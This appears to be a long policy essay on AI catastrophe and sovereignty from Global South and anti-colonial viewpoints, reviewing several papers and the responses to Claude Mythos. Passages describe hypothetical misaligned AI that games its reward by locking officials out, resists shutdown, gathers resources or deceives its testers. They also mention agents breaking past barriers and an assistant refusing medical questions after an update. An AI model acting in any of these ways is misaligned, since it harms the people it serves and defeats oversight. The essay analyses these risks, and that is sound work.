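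They then break each risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets it do harm) and an exposure (where the two meet). Their main example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same, but African health systems were weaker and large areas were exposed. Ireri and colleagues fear that AI developers will make the same mistake by studying the model and ignoring the place where people use it.

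A risk must also pass tests of amplification and suddenness. Amplification means the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Suddenness means the harm arrives fast enough to seem like a break with earlier events and overwhelm ordinary ways of coping. Ireri and colleagues would call a thousand deaths spread over ten years a societal impact of AI, because they would fail the test of suddenness.

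### Incitement without the internet

One danger they sketch is AI-written incitement that reaches people who are offline. They give no numbers, so the details and figures in this example are invented. Suppose an armed group wants to start ethnic killings in a region where few people use the internet. It asks a frontier model for radio scripts and text messages in six local languages, each built around a local grievance. The hazard is the group's use of the model. The region is vulnerable because it has few police and no fact-checkers. Radio, phones and gossip create the exposure, so the messages can harm people who have never used AI.

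Suppose that 400 people die in three weeks. That is sudden and meets the threshold of hundreds of deaths within weeks. Whether it passes the test of amplification depends on what the group could have done without AI. If it could have written in only one language and would have caused 50 deaths, AI raised the toll past the threshold, and this is a severe AI risk. If the group would have caused 300 deaths without AI, it would have crossed the threshold anyway, so the case fails the test even though AI added 100 deaths.

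The test could therefore exclude AI harm in the most violent places, where people can already kill hundreds. Ireri and colleagues chose a strict test so that scarce money would go where AI is the main source of danger. That is a sensible way to decide which models and dangers to examine first, but would be a poor way to count AI's victims. In this example, an evaluator could ask the model for incitement in all six languages and check whether it refuses each time.

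### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Every threshold involves a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate. In *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World*, an essay for the American research institute Data & Society, Ranjit Singh (2025) calls the power to make such judgements "epistemic authority". Whoever has it decides what counts as a good answer, a real harm or an acceptable risk. (This is a different Singh from the co-author of the essay on existential outcomes.)

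The essay opens with a seemingly invented case. A nurse at a remote clinic finds that an AI health assistant refuses to answer questions it answered the day before. Engineers thousands of miles away updated the model overnight without asking anyone at the clinic, which the contract allows.

Suppose the engineers did this because the model sometimes recommended the wrong dose. In a city with plenty of doctors, a refusal is probably safer than a bad answer. At a clinic with no doctor, it may leave the nurse to guess. Patients run a risk either way, but the company chose which one. Ranjit Singh wants buyers to be able to delay, reverse or check such updates, and to demand audits that cover local languages and dialects. They should also reject any system they couldn't later leave.

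Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the dominant definition of existential risk on grounds similar to Gebru and Torres's. They add that the definition is undemocratic because it suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

These arguments give people in the South a good claim to a say in which risks are worth taking, but they don't establish how large the risks are. Kenya's government could decide that a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable, but it would still need evidence about whether the chance is 1%, 10% or close to zero.

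### AI that nobody directs

A wider definition of catastrophe could include AI that acts beyond anyone's control, but Singh and Vale mostly replace that danger with others. They object to writers who present AI as "progressing outside of human control", because they think the pursuit of profit drives its progress. They also say that present and near-future risks in the South "merit greater concern" than the future risks other people emphasise.

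One of their examples makes this replacement harder to justify. They cite a UN panel's report that forces in Libya had used weapons with a "fire, forget, and find" capability against retreating troops. Somebody chose to launch these weapons, but an operator has less control over whom a weapon kills when it finds its own target. The pursuit of profit may explain why a company built such a weapon, but that does not mean anyone can recall it after launch.

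*Astra* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a list of AI risks for India, sorts harms in areas such as schools and lending into 37 classes, including caste bias. It excludes superintelligence that escapes human oversight because this remains speculative in India's current use of AI. It also excludes digital colonialism, unless that causes an observable incident in a particular Indian system. Aggarwal and colleagues say that both deserve serious study. Still, their choice shows the drawback of defining risk only from documented experience. Such a definition can't include a disaster that has not happened yet, and it can easily miss a slow loss of national capability.

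Ireri and colleagues do include misalignment, but conclude that Africa does not have its own kind, because developers train models with the same mathematics everywhere. A model that learns to exploit a badly chosen target will do so "in Lagos or London". But African conditions may reveal faults that tests elsewhere missed. In their example, a person still directs a model with skills in biology, and could use it to design a toxic agent because its safety training fails in some languages.

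They come closer to addressing loss of control when they discuss system-theoretic process analysis, which engineers use to find potential accidents caused by failures of control between people and machines. A slow internet connection could stop a human supervisor from controlling an AI agent, and a power cut could disable the equipment meant to contain it. If the invented West African ministry's model began cancelling valid claims while the clerk was offline, the clerk couldn't stop it until the connection returned. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend designs that stay safe without constant human supervision.

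Unreliable power and internet are ordinary in many African countries, and they make AI harder to stop. This is the best evidence that a definition of catastrophe based on Southern experience can include loss of control. The framework is less useful for a disaster with no precedent, because Ireri and colleagues suggest working backwards from known harms. They accept that their focus on how AI amplifies existing dangers leaves out entirely new ones.

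### How gradual harms could add up

AI may cause a catastrophe without any system escaping human control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk. In the second, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional account of 2040, in which catastrophe happens without any single AI system taking over the world. AI-generated lies have made sensible public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Smaller countries must join an American or a Chinese technology bloc or risk economic isolation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power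 on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and people no longer trust one another or their governments enough to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to expect damage to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. Connections also carry vaccines, food and money, and the pandemic did not cause a global collapse.

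If Kasirzadeh is right, people who fear extinction should care about lost jobs in Manila because such losses may contribute to a global collapse. Singh and Vale think the losses matter because they harm the people in Manila. The two views support many of the same policies today, but if researchers showed that a global collapse was very unlikely, Kasirzadeh's reason for concern would mostly disappear, while Singh and Vale's would remain.

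Accumulative risk also fits badly with the test of suddenness. Ireri and colleagues would probably count the blackout but not the years of lost trust and work before it, so a government that used only their framework would start looking for harm too late. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds a reason to plan for this early. Gradual harm is hard to notice because there may be no single event that clearly breaks a rule, but the paper notes that "lower visibility does not establish lower significance".

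Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let the decline continue, arguing that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who notice the damage and organise against it. Their resistance might slow AI down or change its direction, but it could also start a major social conflict before advanced AI arrives. Colonial history supports the point about resistance, since colonised peoples fought back for generations and many won independence. But by then, many of them had lost land, languages and a large part of their population.

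## The case that sovereignty requires human control over AI

Many colonised peoples won back the right to decide their own future. Some writers argue that advanced AI could take that right away from every people at once, and that countries which don't build it therefore deserve a say in whether and how others do. These writers often share the critics' objections to foreign ownership, but they think local ownership would achieve little if nobody could control the AI.

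### The argument from imposed risk

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the explosion might start an uncontrolled chain reaction in the Earth's atmosphere. Scientists judged the chance vanishingly small, and the test went ahead. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, uses the story in a 2026 report on extreme AI risks, summarised in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026). The scientists were right, but they took the risk on behalf of everyone on Earth, including people in India and Nigeria, who were under British rule and had no say.

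The argument about AI has the same form. Self-determination means that a people decides its own future. An AI system that nobody could control might leave no people able to do this, including those who had no part in building it. Refusing to buy it wouldn't protect them, and a right to object would be useless once the system had escaped. Self-determination must therefore include some say in whether and how companies build such systems.

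If this is right, sovereignty requires human control. But human control doesn't guarantee sovereignty, since the humans in control may all be in California.

People outside the Global South make parts of the same argument. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warns that machines could take over key decisions across global society. Marshall's title refers to the sovereignty of humanity as a whole, without specifying which humans would hold it.

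One objection is that countries impose risks on each other all the time. German power stations add to droughts in Kenya, but few people think Kenya should be able to veto each power station. AI would be different if the damage were both global and permanent, since nobody could compensate the victims or correct the mistake. Even then, the argument supports giving other countries a say more clearly than giving them a veto, and its strength depends on how likely the disaster is. The Strategic Foresight Group deals with this by putting the burden of proof on developers and governments, who would have to show that they have dangerous systems under adequate control.

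### The leverage of apparent bystanders

A country may have a claim but lack the power to press it. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) ask whether countries far from the leading AI companies can affect the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human wellbeing around the world. They assume the reader finds it plausible that misaligned AI could cause one, and don't argue for it.

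Some countries could have influence over AI because companies need places to train their models. In 2023, researchers estimated that only about 325 to 1,400 of the world's data centres were large enough to host an AI supercomputer. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over the next ten years, while India's own fastest supercomputer ranked 75th in the world. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments in this position make developers report large training runs, inspect data centres at random, and require a pause if a model in training proves highly capable and misaligned. They accept that American regulation would probably matter more, since the leading companies are American.

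Open-weight models are another source of influence. Developers in India or Singapore have the skill to retrain a published model, and might make it less safe but just as capable. Their governments could require risk assessments, and official approval before anyone releases the riskiest versions.

The proposal about data labour is less convincing. Companies make models safer partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to prefer the better ones. Much of this work happens in poorer countries, and one contractor paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest raising the minimum wage and taxes for this industry, which would help the workers and make highly capable AI more expensive to build. But if a company employed 1,000 Kenyans at $15 a day for 250 days, their wages would total $3.75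 million, and doubling them would add little more than 1% to the cost of a $300 million model. A company might also respond by doing less safety training. Abungu and colleagues concede that the richest companies could probably pay.

They have a stronger case on international rules, because poorer countries have changed these before. A 1994 trade agreement required every member to protect patents on medicines for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa led other developing countries in arguing that public health should come first, and in 2001 a group of African states and their allies asked for a special meeting. That November, all members of the World Trade Organization agreed that governments could license cheap copies of patented drugs. Countries without factories had to wait until 2003 for permission to import them.

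This is good evidence that poor countries can defeat rich companies in a negotiation. But those countries were asking for permission to do something themselves, and some already had factories that could make the drugs. With frontier AI, they would be asking someone else to stop, which a government in Nairobi or Brasília would find harder to enforce.

The same influence could make AI more dangerous. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India insisted that developing countries needed room for economic growth, and the final agreement placed greater demands on rich countries than on poor ones. If Southern governments decided that highly capable AI was equally essential to their development, they might support weak international rules and let companies train models in their countries with little scrutiny. Abungu and colleagues therefore want to organise training conferences to teach officials about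 the dangers.

The 2023 paper argues almost entirely from leverage. It opens with a quotation saying that AI governance must be "watertight everywhere", and it treats India or Brazil mainly as places where a disaster could begin or be prevented. A person could accept all of this and still think that Indians have no special right to be consulted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal, shows how easily this can happen. It would bring the largest training runs into one US-led public-private partnership, and perhaps eventually reserve the most advanced chips for it. It cites Abungu and colleagues, but leaves what bargaining power the Global South might have to "further research".

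### Six dangers for Southern countries

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, give the reasons that the earlier paper took for granted. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They exclude China and Singapore from the Global South, although Singapore was one of the main examples in the 2023 paper.

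| Danger | How highly capable AI could cause it | Why Southern countries are especially exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher economic conditions | Companies automate work they used to send abroad | Cheap labour is a main advantage in trade |
| Deadlier wars | Drone swarms, cyberattacks and new biological weapons | Frequent conflicts, in which foreign powers arm the factions |
| Lasting dictatorship | AI agents that watch and threaten dissidents indefinitely | Corrupt courts, and civil society groups with little money |
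| Manipulation | Systems that users come to trust as friends | High trust in technology and lower levels of education |
| Cultural subordination | Models trained on Western data and Western preferences | Cultures that the West already dominates |
| Mass death | Misaligned systems that seek power | No specific reason given |

Only the last row is about AI escaping human control. For the other five dangers, Abungu and colleagues name a weakness that AI would make worse, but mass death from misalignment would threaten Norway as much as Niger. The paper's introduction also omits this danger when listing those to come.

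Better methods of controlling AI would make mass death less likely, but they would also make a dictator more secure, which complicates the case for human control. Abungu and colleagues point out that a dictator might prefer AI to soldiers because AI is less likely to disobey an order out of conscience, but only if the dictator can control the AI. A people that wants to govern itself therefore needs both AI that humans can control and courts and elections that decide which humans control it.

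Culture raises a similar problem. One study the paper cites found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and linked the change to training with human feedback. If that link is right, a main method for making models behave well can also make their answers less like those that users in Kano or Lahore would give.

### From faulty rewards to mass death

Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to pursue long-term goals with little human help. They trace misalignment to faulty rewards in training, which can arise when engineers write the rewards as fixed rules or when people judging the system's behaviour mistakenly approve of something bad. On a small scale, faulty rewards already lead some AI systems to win games by exploiting glitches.

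Suppose the invented West African ministry rewards a model for keeping the number of open claims low. A simple model might reject difficult claims. A model that could plan ahead might also detect that officials keep reopening rejected claims, and lock the officials out. This wouldn't require any hostility toward them, because reopening claims raises the number the model is rewarded for keeping low.

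Abungu and colleagues think much more capable systems could go further. As in the theory Seymour attacks, a misaligned system might resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal, and it might eventually seek power. It might disable humanity to prevent interference, or alter the Earth's environment so that computers run faster. Very many people would die, and in the worst case everyone would.

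The most important step in this account is from exploiting a glitch to seeking power, but the account gives it only a few sentences and relies on other writers, such as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Cheating at a game doesn't show that a system can plan against its supervisors. The later break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic make it more plausible that an agent would get past barriers to finish a task, but they don't show that an agent would seek power over people in general.

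Abungu and colleagues then make two moral appeals. The first is that mass deaths are bad anywhere, but would be particularly unjust in Southern countries if they were caused by technology that rich countries developed and mainly benefit from. The second is that extinction would violate the duty to care for future generations, which many Southern ethnic communities recognise.

The appeal to injustice is persuasive for a disaster that would mostly kill people in the Global South. It applies less clearly to extinction, which would also kill the people who built and profited from the technology. The risk would still be unjust to a farmer in Malawi who, unlike the builders, neither chose it nor received anything in return.

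The appeal to future generations cites only a 1955 work by the anthropologist Isaac Schapera on communities in southern Africa, in a single footnote, which is thin support for a claim about many peoples. But the appeal does offer a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on longtermism, because a person who feels a duty to descendants doesn't have to count the people who might one day live in space.

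Abungu and colleagues argue that national laws aren't enough to deal with these dangers. People could get around a ban on a foreign model with a virtual private network, and a government that wanted to slow the model down might not know which data centres were running it. As far as they knew in 2024, no regulator in a Southern country had investigated how anyone was using AI. They therefore want countries to act while companies are still developing the technology. Governments could appoint experts specifically to study highly capable AI, and could form coalitions to pressure the companies and Western states. Researchers and campaigners could press their own governments and seek allies abroad.

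All of these measures depend on persuasion. The 2024 paper explains why Southern countries should want influence, and the 2023 paper explains where they might get it, but neither shows how a coalition could make a company stop.

### What colonial history adds

The 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues discusses both colonial subordination and loss of control over AI, but doesn't derive one from the other. It mentions Western domination several times, cites decolonial studies on culture, and says that weak bargaining power has left Southern countries reliant on rich ones. None of this is part of its argument about how faulty rewards could lead to mass death, or of its proposal that countries should influence how companies build AI.

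The argument from imposed risk also applies to countries that were never colonized. Switzerland, for example, was never a colony and doesn't build the leading AI models. If an American company's AI could kill everyone in Zurich, the Swiss could also complain that nobody had asked them.

That history can still strengthen the claim. The Swiss have money, engineers and allies in Washington. A former colony may lack all three, partly because of how it was ruled, and so face the same danger with less power to object. Its people also have a particular reason to be suspicious when powerful foreigners say that a risky project is for everyone's good. Neither paper makes these connections, but both could, and doing so would explain why the claim is more urgent for Malawi than for Switzerland.

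### AI as the coloniser

Most critics of digital colonialism treat a company or a state as the coloniser, but in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, the lawyer and ethicist Francisco Lobo treats AI itself as the coloniser. Lobo, who writes as a Latin American, compares humanity today to the Aztecs or the Māori just before Europeans arrived. In his version, humans have built the conquerors' ships themselves and powered them with their own data.

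The comparison starts with unequal knowledge. In Gabriel García Márquez's novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, travellers bring magnets and telescopes to the village of Macondo, which they can demonstrate although they aren't scientists. Lobo thinks the people now selling AI are much like them, and quotes the head of an AI company, who told CNN that even top engineers don't understand how their models work. This helps to explain how a company could own a technology without controlling it, which theories of corporate power often overlook. But unlike the Aztecs facing Hernán Cortés, engineers can copy a model, test it thousands of times and usually turn it off.

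Lobo also expects some people to help AI against humanity, as local people often helped colonisers. One example is La Malinche, the Indigenous woman who assisted Cortés. Another is Urban, a Hungarian engineer who offered to make cannons for the Byzantine emperor. When the emperor turned him down, Urban went to the Ottomans, who used his cannons to take Constantinople in 1453.

Urban acted like an AI company that moves to a more welcoming country when one government refuses it. La Malinche's story is more complicated than Lobo suggests. She had been enslaved before she met Cortés, and many of the peoples who fought beside him wanted to be free of Aztec rule. If colonial history is a guide, the people most likely to side with a new power are those the old one treated badly. People who want humanity to stand together against AI therefore have a reason to care how humans treat one another.

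The analogy is most valuable when applied to benevolent rule. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would protect people even after it became smarter than them. Lobo replies that such an AI might still harm people for what it took to be their own good. Canada and Australia did this to Indigenous children by forcing them into schools meant to replace their culture with a Western one. Lobo adds that Latin Americans rebelled against "Mother Spain".

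This gives the case for human control a basis in anti-colonial thought that the other two papers lack. Colonised peoples demanded self-government as well as better treatment, even if a foreign administrator might have built more railways. By the same reasoning, an AI that made everyone healthy and rich, but that nobody could overrule, would still violate self-determination. An anti-colonial thinker therefore has good reason to reject such a system, even though many researchers would call it well aligned.

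The analogy fails in other ways. Spaniards came to Mexico from outside, with plans of their own, whereas people design AI, pay for it and decide where to install it. If an AI system harms someone in Bogotá, there will usually be a company to sue. Treating AI as the coloniser could help that company escape responsibility. Birhane gave a similar warning about the belief that AI has godlike power. Lobo suggests that AI might study the rise and fall of empires and learn to overthrow humanity. But a model can learn the history of Rome without acquiring the goal of conquest, so the suggestion needs separate evidence.

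The analogy also makes humanity seem more equal than it is. Lobo discusses how AI companies underpay data workers in Kenya and Colombia before turning to humanity as a whole. Yet if all humans are the colonised people, an investor in San Francisco and a data worker in Nairobi are victims of the same conquest. Both might die in an extinction, but the investor would probably have more ways to escape a smaller disaster, and only the investor makes money from the risk in the meantime.

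Lobo raises the possibility that AI could claim self-determination. It might see escaping human control as decolonisation. This would be a serious problem for the argument for human control if AI systems had interests of their own, but nobody has established that they do. Even if they did, a right to self-determination would not entitle them to govern others.

Lobo proposes a debate about AI modeled on the Valladolid debate. Around 1550, the Spanish king ordered a halt to conquest in the Americas until scholars could decide whether it was morally justified. Lobo points out that humans today, unlike Indigenous Americans then, have the power to pause the development that threatens them. Spaniards conducted the first debate among themselves, and Lobo admits that people remember it more for the writing it produced than for its results. A second debate would have to include the people at risk,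 and those with the power to pause AI are mostly in the United States and China.

### Responses to Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave these arguments a practical test on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to a closed network of partners. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic considered AI models better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. AIEONME's *The Glasswing Trilogy* reports that Anthropic named twelve partners, none from the Global South, and asks who decides which countries reach the frontier, "and by what right?"

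Much of the response was about unequal preparation. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha calls the South an "early bearer of consequences". A bank in Jakarta or Lagos runs much the same software as one in New York, but Anthropic's partners could start looking for flaws first. Nugraha wants a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" whose members would warn each other of dangers and bargain together. The name comes from the Cold War group of states that joined neither bloc. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, also argues that global rules won't be enough for a continent that is highly exposed to harm and has little influence, and calls for stronger regional and national responses.

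Asking for access to a dangerous model is different from asking whether anyone should build it. A central bank that wants Mythos to repair its systems has accepted that Mythos exists. Giving every government a copy would be fairer, but it would also give thieves more places to steal it from. Countries could reconcile the two demands by asking for the right to test a model before its release and to object if it fails. That would give them information and a say without spreading the model widely.

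Countries that rely on foreign AI can also lose access to it. STL Partners' *What the Mythos ban means for AI sovereignty* reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to disable both models for all foreign nationals. A foreign hospital that relied on either model would have lost access to it.

Other writers connected Mythos more directly to loss of control. Writing for an American institute, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should not treat the model only as a tool that criminals might misuse. Some African commentators had similar worries. AFRIKA CENTRL (2026), in the Johannesburg newsletter *The Agentic Year!*, discussed African digital sovereignty together with AI agents that need little or no supervision.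 In another newsletter, *One company's conscience is not a governance framework*, enamara warned that engineers who compress models to fit on a laptop will eventually compress the models' hacking abilities too. This creates a "double bind" for Africa, because the small models that could free Africans from foreign cloud companies could also arm anyone who wanted to attack them.

The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, resolves this conflict in favour of control. Its blog post *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* warns that open-source AI will soon be able to improve itself "with no way to switch it off", and calls for an end to open models. It names OpenAI as a company that pursues them, although OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, and the evidence does not justify its confident prediction about self-improvement. Despite these flaws, the post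 shows that an African institution wants less access to AI because it fears that nobody will be able to stop it.

In South Asia, the Strategic Foresight Group makes one of the fullest cases. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, released its report at the International Federation of the Red Cross in Geneva in July 2026. The report lists loss of meaningful human control as one of four extreme risks, and mentions systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deceive the people testing them. Founding Fuel highlights its argument that states with large markets have "significant leverage" even if they build no frontier models. A government that buys software for hundreds of millions of people can demand proof that someone can shut it down. That demand is a stronger lever than any in the 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues, since a company that ignores it loses sales. This leverage would help India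 much more than Malawi, unless smaller countries bought software together.

Latin American writers disagree sharply about whether to fear AI itself, as Lobo does, or the corporations that own it, as Reynaldo Aragon does. In September 2026 the Brazilian site Outras Palavras published Aragon's essay on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Aragon (2026), in *IA*, argues that the hypothetical danger of superintelligence hides a real one, which is that corporations are seizing enough knowledge to reorganise human relations. Aragon also concludes that societies must stop the corporations, so a Brazilian voter who shares either fear could support a limit on the most powerful models.

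### Whether the concern is imported

Some critics will suspect that this position comes from AI safety circles in Britain and the United States, and that Southern writers merely repeat it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives material grounds for this suspicion, arguing that institutions in the Global North define safety in terms of existential risk and keeping up with the frontier, and that for Southern countries this means "enforced technological underdevelopment". For example, if regulators supervise all models above a certain level of computing power, local developers may find the rules too expensive to follow and rent foreign models instead. The rules also miss the simpler surveillance tools that companies already export to Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

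When the 2024 paper appeared, Cecil Abungu was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also coordinated the ILINA Program, to which all three of the 2023 paper's authors belonged. Marie Victoire Iradukunda was studying at Harvard and held a fellowship with its AI safety student team. Aquila Hassan worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Raqda Sayidali was a student at Strathmore University and a researcher at ILINA. Duncan Cass-Beggs worked for the publisher, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, which has received money from the Canadian and Ontario governments and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. The 2023 paper has no funding statement.

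Some of the ideas are also imported. The account of how AI might seek power comes mostly from researchers in rich countries. Even Lobo's reference to the conquistadors has an American source, a book by Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, that compares the arrival of AI to the arrival of the conquistadors.

In the 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues also admit that poor countries might not want to tax data labour, since they could lose the jobs, and suggest that "aid and loan conditions" could persuade them. This should worry any critic of colonialism, because lenders have often used such conditions to dictate policy to former colonies. A country that taxed data labour because a foreign lender required it would be giving up the self-determination that the tax is meant to protect.

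None of this shows that the authors' judgement isn't their own. Anti-colonial movements used many ideas that came from Europe, including nationalism and socialism, and Lobo points out that the spread of English is itself a result of empire. An African researcher who studies at Cambridge can find an argument there and decide it is sound. To assume otherwise would repeat the mistake of treating Africans as passive.

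These writers have also changed what they borrowed. Five of the six dangers in the 2024 paper concern the economies, wars, governments and cultures of the Global South, and Segun and colleagues count "data-colonial dependency" among Africa's AI safety risks. The 2023 paper criticises its own field, noting that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of such work, sought policy staff who specialised in the United States, Britain, the European Union or China.

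A fairer test of imported ideas is whether the policies that follow from them give people in the South more power or less. Random inspections of a Mumbai data centre by Indian officials would give them more power, while a single American-led project with first claim on the best chips would give them less, even if it made AI safer.

The charge is most damaging when it is about representation. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and other statements by African governments from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of twelve countries and the African Union. It found that they all presented AI mainly as a means of development, and that their concerns about safety were uneven, fairly shallow and overwhelmingly about the near term. The governments may have had no staff to study anything else. Still, a Kenyan researcher who warns of a danger that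 Kenya's government has never mentioned can't yet claim to speak for Kenya, even if the warning is right.

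## What the evidence says about the distraction argument

African governments nearly always raise near-term concerns about AI safety, so warnings of extinction have probably not distracted them much. But critics who call the warnings a distraction mostly mean that they distract newspaper readers, donors and lawmakers in richer countries, whose choices affect everyone else. Researchers can check three of the critics' claims: that talk of catastrophe lowers concern about present harm, that it benefits AI firms, and that there is no runaway AI to lose control of.

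### Survey experiments on public concern

If extinction warnings distract people, reading several should make them worry less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

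The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected people's ratings.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
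| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would look statistically significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 below them clearly remained significant. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing present harm. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

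One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. A critic would predict this, since almost any harm seems minor compared with extinction. After adjustment, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found nothing similar. However, the third study wasn't an exact repeat, because its participants rated every kind of outcome, while those in the second study rated one statement of each kind.

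The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines displace people's other worries, but they can't show what months of such headlines would do. On rating scales, people can also call everything important without having to choose between problems. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

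All the participants were in the United States or Britain. A reader in Nairobi who knows someone filtering violent text for an AI company might respond differently, and the experiment would be easy to repeat there.

Talking about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that extinction campaigns have not led to sustained public action. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise people over AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out which messages work. If they are right, the public is hard to distract with talk of extinction, and campaigners who rely on it may be having little effect.

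### Laws, summits, grants and news

Although people can worry about two things at once, officials have limited time to work on them. If a donor has both of the invented West African ministry's AI officials studying frontier risk, the ministry can't investigate rejected benefit claims, however angry the public is about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence about individuals that leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulation are diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

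The best evidence for the distraction argument would be a funder or regulator that dropped work on present harms to work on extinction risk. If spending and lawmaking on present harms kept growing as warnings about extinction spread, that would count against the argument, though both might have grown faster without the warnings.

The critics' best example is the agendas of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality shared the fourth. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that international meetings naturally discuss global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming and leave habitat loss to others. This is a weak reply to critics of digital colonialism, because the problems they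 describe are international too. Kenya can't act alone to solve the problem of an American company hiring Kenyans through a contractor to filter its model's outputs.

The summits have since changed, and the 2026 summit in India came with companies' promises to invest in data centres. If data workers still don't have a roundtable, discussion of investment may now be a bigger reason than discussion of extinction.

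Laws give less support to the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. The order came five months after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. This evidence is now dated, because President Trump revoked Biden's order and California later passed SB-53, which does address catastrophic risk. Still, it shows that lawmakers worked on present harms while warnings about extinction were prominent.

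*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 paper on global AI rules, reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The paper quotes this statement in support of the critics. The statement also suggests that at least one institution in a rich country noticed the danger of distraction and resisted it.

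The few available figures show no obvious loss of funding. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1 million in 2021, to cover three years. In August 2023, after the warnings had spread, it gave $1.1 million to cover two years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, and these donors are American. The figures don't show whether a labour-rights group in Nairobi found it harder to raise money.

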